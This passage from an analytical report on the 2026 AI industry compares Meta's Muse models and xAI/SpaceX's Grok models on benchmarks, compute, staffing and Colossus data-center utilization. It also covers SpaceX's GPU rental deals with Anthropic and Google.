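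Version 5 also relies more on private questions and withheld answers than version 4.2, in which they made up 40 percent of the weight. The Muse models' results on private tests count against the suspicion that Meta had tuned them to the public ones, which this change invites and the episode with Llama 4 and the voting site strengthens. Models tuned that way should do badly on private tests generally, and the Muse models did not. On AA-Briefcase, a private test of long office projects, Muse Wonder scored 1659, well below Claude Sonnet 5.5's 1812 but above the 1609 of Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place on the Index the day after version 5 came out.

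A weakness in technical work fits the results better. In early November, Artificial Analysis' *Unabhängige Analyse von KI* compared models by subject. Wonder Full trailed Opus 5.5 by 3 points in strategy and operations, 4 in finance and 10 in engineering. The data company Surge AI runs a coding test in which agents must choose designs and spot hidden risks in unfamiliar systems. Muse Wonder scored 16.1 percent on it, against 50.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 31.1 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Tuning may still have inflated Meta's older scores somewhat, but it is not needed to explain the fall.

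Muse Wonder was also expensive for its score. It cost $6.95 per Index task, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol scored 11 points higher for $1.27. Meta did better at the cheap end of the market. Its Muse Ember, released in November, matched the score of Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at about a third of the cost.

Wang's description was therefore fair for office work but too generous for coding and science. By mid-November, newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI had moved further ahead, and the leader scored 65 points, at least 15 more than Wonder Full. Users of the Arena poll saw a smaller gap and ranked a Muse model fourth.

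### SemiAnalysis's case for Meta

In July 2026, before most of these results, Kan and colleagues argued that a frontier model needs data, talent and compute. They thought Meta was the only company outside OpenAI and Anthropic on track to be world class in all three. Meta had 3,000 engineers for data and its expensive recruits for talent. Advertising would pay for the compute, Meta had no cloud business competing for the chips, and Zuckerberg was willing to spend more cash than the company brought in. They thought it "very possible" that Meta would be better than Google within six months.

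They were right for a while. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third among AI developers and Google seventh, though the gap in scores was small. Two days earlier, Meta's best model had led Google's by 62 to 59. Google returned to the top three after releasing Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. Wonder Full then put Meta back ahead of Google, by 56 to 53, until version 5 appeared. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave Google's next model 59 points on October 28, at least nine more than Wonder Full. The six months run until early January 2027, so the forecast could still come true, but Meta would need another strong release.

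The three-part argument had a weakness when applied to Google. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Google's lab had more compute than Meta's at the end of 2025, and it also had plenty of researchers. Kan and colleagues put Meta ahead because of "the team's focus", which is not one of their three factors. Focus is harder to measure than chips or salaries, and a large company can regain it quickly. Kan and colleagues were more cautious about the leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, which they did not expect Meta to match before the end of 2026 even if all went well.

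They also said they would lose confidence if top researchers left, if Meta disbanded the new data organization, or if it signed a long-term deal to sell its computing power with no way to take it back. Zuckerberg has since told investors that Meta was getting offers for its compute "at a significant premium over what we paid for it" (quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *License to Chase the AI Frontier*). Renting out spare chips for a few months would not hurt MSL much, but a commitment of several years would mean Meta had found a better use for its chips than its own models.

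### Why Meta's recovery does not isolate talent

The improvement in Meta's models under MSL cannot be credited to new staff alone, because Meta changed nearly everything at once. Its AI developers had four times as much compute at the end of 2025 as a year earlier. Meta also rebuilt its training methods, trained larger base models and put thousands of engineers to work on data. As Raschka (2026) notes about the Index in general, a difference in scores is not enough to tell which design choice caused it, because training data, reasoning settings and the compute a model uses while answering all affect the result.

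Muse Spark came out before Meta reassigned the 3,000 engineers, so their work cannot explain its performance. The efficiency claim suggests that better methods and data curation did contribute, and this is the best evidence here for the new team's value. Muse Wonder's results are stronger evidence for compute. Meta reports that Wonder Full did better on unfamiliar tasks than Muse Spark 1.3's results would have predicted, and attributes this to the larger base models. However, by October the engineers had been writing tasks for more than four months, so their work may also have contributed to Muse Wonder.

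Even with a perfect record of dates, it would be hard to separate the effects of Meta's chips from those of its hiring, because the two were connected. Patel and colleagues write that Meta recruited researchers partly by promising them unrivaled compute per person, so the chips helped it hire. Scale brought both specialists and expertise in data. The people from OpenAI's computing team came to help Meta build more data centers. MBI Deep Dives suggests a common cause: nearly all the top model developers are founder-led companies, and founders have more freedom to spend heavily on an uncertain payoff. If so, Zuckerberg's control of Meta explains both the hiring and the chips, and comparing founder-led labs would not easily separate their effects.

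## xAI's Colossus, Grok's standing and the renting of GPUs to rivals

xAI's models are a better test of compute than Llama 4, because xAI put several times as much of it into training them. Two of them ranked first for a while in 2025. In May 2026, however, the company agreed to rent its first data center to Anthropic.

### Building Colossus 1 and 2

xAI installed the first 100,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 in 122 days in 2024 and the next 100,000 in another 92, according to Sacra's *xAI's Colossus GPU Advantage*. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, counted about 200,000 H100s and H200s (an H200 is an H100 with more memory) and 30,000 GB200s from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. By Epoch AI's estimates, Colossus 1 was the world's largest AI data center from September 2024 until June 2025, when a site that Amazon was building for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, passed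 it.

xAI saved time by moving into existing buildings and generating its own electricity instead of waiting for a grid connection, as measuredai, in *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, explains. The speed had a cost for the neighbors. Civil rights groups protested that the site's dozens of gas turbines worsened air pollution in a predominantly Black neighborhood, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* (2026).

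xAI began Colossus 2 in March 2025 by buying a million-square-foot warehouse in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that by August 2026 the site held 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about four times as many as Colossus 1, and had cost $35.8 billion. In September it was the largest operating AI data center, at 946 megawatts. By November, New Carlisle had overtaken it again, with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor share the chips at Colossus 2.

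### First place in 2025

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 and said it had used ten times the compute of earlier leading models. Grok 3 took first place in the Arena poll. Grok 4 followed in July, and xAI said it had expanded reinforcement learning to the scale of pre-training. That model entered the Intelligence Index in first place, ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google.

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, reproduced in *Power & grid demand*, are about eight times as high for Grok 3 as for Llama 3 405B, which suggests that xAI's claims about scale were roughly right.

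| Model | Developer | Operations | Multiple of Behemoth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0 × 10^26 | 10 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 4.0 × 10^26 | 8 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 3.2 × 10^26 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.3 × 10^25 | 1.3 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta | 5.0 × 10^25 | 1 |

Training Grok 3 took about as much compute as 100,000 H100s deliver in 90 days. Meta could have attempted a run of that size for Llama 4 but did not. xAI was less than two years old at the time and probably could not have reached first place so soon without Colossus. This is the best evidence in either company's history that a large GPU fleet can make up for a late start.

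Grok 4 led the Index for only about a month. OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook it in August 2025 with roughly an eighth of the training compute, by Epoch's estimate. The table leaves out experiments, which took up most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so OpenAI may not have used less compute overall. But it clearly got more performance from each operation in the final training run.

### The fall behind

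By early 2026 xAI was well behind. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* called Grok 4 and its successor, Grok 4.1, "underwhelming". It ranked xAI second of five labs for compute, fourth for models and last for talent, and predicted that Anthropic would lead overall at the end of the year despite ranking it last for compute.

Anthropic led the Index in November, so the forecast looks good. Its success is weaker evidence that compute matters little, because FutureSearch probably ranked the labs' compute incorrectly. It credited xAI with a planned expansion to more than a million GPUs, but Epoch's later estimates for the end of 2025 put xAI last of the five labs and Anthropic third. Anthropic also acquired more compute during much of 2026, some of it from Musk.

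SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 for $250 billion in stock. Free Malaysia Today reports that more than 50 researchers and engineers left after the merger, including some from the group that built the infrastructure for new frontier models. In March, Musk said he was rebuilding the company "from the foundations up". In October, he said he would rename the unit again, to SpaceXSI, after President Trump began promoting the term "super intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026).

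虎嗅网's *合计700亿美元* (2026) relays, in Chinese, The Information's report that eight of xAI's co-founders had left. The pre-training team had shrunk from more than 20 people to fewer than five by mid-May, and Grok's coding model project had gone through at least four leaders in a few months. An employee had also accidentally deleted training data for the coding product, which set the company back two or three weeks. The pre-training figures come from one anonymous person, so they are much less certain than the general point that xAI was losing researchers.

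The Information also reported that xAI trained its coding model on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude for several months. After Anthropic cut off xAI's access in January, some engineers continued through personal accounts. Musk testified in May that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train Grok, and called the practice common in the industry. If the report is right, xAI was using competitors' models to make up for gaps in its own research that more GPUs would not have filled.

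### Why GPUs stood idle

According to IT之家's summary of a New York Times report from November 23, 2026, less than half of Colossus's capacity was in use in 2025. Several executives suggested renting out the rest, but Musk refused until Anthropic approached him in April 2026.

People often misread the other figure, xAI's 11 percent utilization. It is the share of their peak speed that the chips reached in practice, but Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* suggests that the other 89 percent of the chips were switched off. The result is still very poor. Wccftech puts Meta and Google at 43 to 46 percent, so 500,000 GPUs at 11 percent do about as much work as 125,000 at Meta's or Google's rate.

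The number is fairly well sourced for a leak. Business Insider first reported it from an internal memo, and The Information got it separately from a person who had seen the data. According to KOCPC, the memo was written by xAI's president, Michael Nicolls, who called the rate "embarrassingly low" and set a target of 50 percent. The number covers only a few weeks, so it should not be applied to the earlier training of Grok 3 and Grok 4.

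*SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, Bloomberg, 2026) attributes the trouble at Colossus 1 to its location and aging network. xAI had wanted to train its largest models across three sites, but Colossus 1 was more than 10 miles from the other two. Light alone takes about 80 microseconds to cover 10 miles of fiber, a long delay for GPUs that work in lockstep.

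Colossus 1 also held several generations of chips, so during training the faster chips had to wait for the slower ones. The newer sites avoid this problem because they use Blackwell chips almost exclusively.

Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources, and SpaceX did not comment. The Information separately reported the problem with mixed chips. Together, the accounts make it likely that Colossus 1 had become awkward for training by 2026, but some retellings overstate the problem. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, wrote that SpaceX could not make the facility work for its own models, but xAI had trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 there.

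The capacity more likely sat idle because the site was too small and too slow to train the next big model by itself, and too far from Colossus 2 to help train it there. The mix of chips doesn't seem enough to explain it, since about 200,000 of the roughly 230,000 GPUs were H100s or H200s, which do arithmetic at the same speed, and xAI could have run a job on those alone.

The loss of staff doesn't fully explain it either. Colossus was less than half used in 2025, but many of the reported departures came after February 2026. Some researchers had left earlier, and SemiAnalysis wrote of a "talent exodus" in September 2025, but xAI had more than 20 people in pre-training in spring 2025 and was still not using all its chips. Musk's refusal to rent them out was a management decision that had little to do with how many researchers he had.

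### Cursor and the summer recovery

Musk looked outside xAI for the skills it lacked. According to 虎嗅网, he told staff early in 2026 that the French developer Mistral would help with pre-training and Cursor with the later stages. The talks with Mistral broke down. In April SpaceX gave Cursor access to its data centers and took an option to buy the company for $60 billion, with a $10 billion fee if it did not buy. In *What SpaceX's Cursor Deal Says About xAI*, Peers took the deal as a sign that xAI could not catch up by itself. SpaceX later went ahead with the purchase.

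In July, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). It reached fourth place on the Index. Grok 4.6 followed in August and scored 61 points, behind only Claude Opus 5 at 63 and Claude Fable 5 at 62 (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier*). On the same version of the Index, Grok 4.5 scored 56 and Grok 4.3 scored 38.

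Grok 4.6 was also cheap to run. On a private test of long office projects, it took about half as many steps as Opus 5 and read a quarter as much text, although Opus 5's work was better. It cost $0.84 per Index task, the same as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which scored slightly lower.

Grok held third place for about three weeks, until Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 took it in early September. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 on September 21. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reports that the company credited the model's improvement to a new base model and harder reinforcement learning tasks. In SpaceX's own tests, Grok 4.7 easily beat Claude Fable 5.1 on legal work and chip design, but trailed GPT-6 Astra on chip design.

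The Index became less favorable to Grok in late October, when no model from outside Anthropic and OpenAI scored above 50 in the first version 5 ranking. If Artificial Analysis had tested Grok 4.7 by then, the model was at least eight points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Part of the drop may come from the choice of tests, as it did for Meta, because version 5 removed GDPval-AA, the office-work test on which Grok 4.6 had done especially well.

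Grok 5 should be a better test of what Colossus 2 can do. SpaceX wrote in its May prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, that the model was "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II". The filing included no release date, and the main models SpaceX released from July to September were all versions of Grok 4.

### What Anthropic and Google pay

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would take all the capacity of Colossus 1, more than 220,000 GPUs. Five weeks later, SpaceX's final prospectus described a larger deal of about 325,000 GPUs across both Colossus sites. The two companies expanded the deal again before Anthropic filed its own registration statement in October. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the filings. 虎嗅网 and Popa (2026), in *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power*, report the Google terms from SpaceX's filing on that deal.

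| Agreement | Monthly fee | GPUs | Runs until | Earliest 90-day notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as of June 2026 | $1.25 billion | About 325,000 | May 2029 | After three months |
| Anthropic, as of October 2026 | About $3.1 billion at full delivery | – | 2029 | January and March 2027 |
| Google | $920 million | About 110,000 | June 2029 | After December 2026 |

Anthropic expects full delivery in December and could pay up to $120.5 billion. These terms are the best-sourced facts about the rentals because both companies face legal penalties for misleading investors. The totals are uncertain because either side can leave in 2027.

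Google agreed to pay about $11.50 an hour per GPU, more than twice as much as Anthropic did in June (about $5.30). Google's price is probably higher because its chips are newer, since Anthropic's share included the old ones at Colossus 1. Google said the deal was for temporary capacity to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI agent platform.

Anthropic needed the GPUs because demand for Claude had exceeded its capacity, and it loosened its usage limits as soon as it announced the deal. The compute would go mainly to inference for Claude subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Mixing chip types matters much less for inference than for training, because each copy of a model runs on a small group of GPUs and doesn't wait for the other copies.

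Under the May deal, Anthropic used the chips for less demanding work than training a leading model, so the deal does not show that Anthropic could train one on them where xAI had failed. The Deep Dive's report covered only the initial capacity, and Anthropic may use the later additions differently.

### Whether renting meant giving up

Many commentators read the Anthropic deal as a surrender. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026), from the news outlet Puck, suggested that xAI "may be waving the white flag". On this view, a company that keeps losing its researchers gets little value from its GPUs, and a rival with a better model can afford to pay more for those GPUs than the company could earn by using them itself.

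The New York Times reported in November that in August Musk had briefly renamed a chat group of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". Grok 4.6 came within two points of first place that same month, and in the same period Musk threatened to fire anyone who wasted GPUs. The name looks more like a taunt meant to make engineers work harder than a sign that he had decided to stop competing.

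Musk told staff that "the only thing that matters for competitiveness is revenue per GPU, not benchmarks", according to *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Ehsan, 2026). That remark is widely quoted, but he went on to warn that if a company can't pay for its GPUs, "you either go bankrupt or you become a computer rental company". He was describing the rental business as close to failure and telling his engineers to make Grok earn money. On November 28 he sounded happier with it, and wrote on X that Google had expressed interest in renting more.

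Renting out GPUs has been very lucrative for SpaceX. At June's rate, Anthropic would pay $15 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Colossus 1 at $12.9 billion, so SpaceX could recover it very quickly, even though the fee also covers some chips at Colossus 2. SpaceX's AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors' figures imply that about $5 billion of that came from Anthropic, if Bloomberg is right that Anthropic is the unnamed "Customer B" in SpaceX's report. Nicolas Owens, an analyst at Morningstar, said SpaceX was earning far more from renting out compute than from Grok.

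SpaceX also had good reason to rent out Colossus 1 even if it planned to keep competing, because the site was poorly suited to its next models and other companies would pay for it immediately. The later expansion is harder to explain. Anthropic's monthly fee is due to rise by about $1.85 billion, and SpaceX can hardly supply that much extra compute from hardware it doesn't need. Some of it probably comes from modern chips that could have trained or run Grok. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that rents are rising for tightly connected clusters and falling for deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer. The clusters that earn the most rent are also the kind Grok needs for training, so the conflict between the two businesses is getting worse.

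Grok's progress over the summer supports a more favorable view of the buildout. SpaceXAI went from far behind to third place within months of losing much of its staff, which would have been very difficult without a large GPU fleet. The chips also helped the company win over Cursor, which wanted compute to train its own models.

The dates complicate this argument, because Grok recovered just after SpaceX had handed Colossus 1 to Anthropic. The recovery therefore did not depend on the idle GPUs, though SpaceX still had Colossus 2, which was growing fast. The obvious new factor was Cursor, and Peers, in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, gave Cursor part of the credit. As with Meta's hiring drive, the extra people and the extra chips arrived too close together for anyone to separate their effects.

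In August Musk told Cursor's staff that Grok was not the market leader and badly needed to catch up, according to Gizmodo, citing The Information. Since then SpaceX has narrowed its AI work. It closed its AI companions project in September, moved engineers from a plan for AI office workers to Grok's core model and coding, and in November broke up the 60-person team behind Grok's image and video generator. The same month it announced plans to spend $74 billion on data centers in Arizona and Texas, which could serve either Grok or its rivals.
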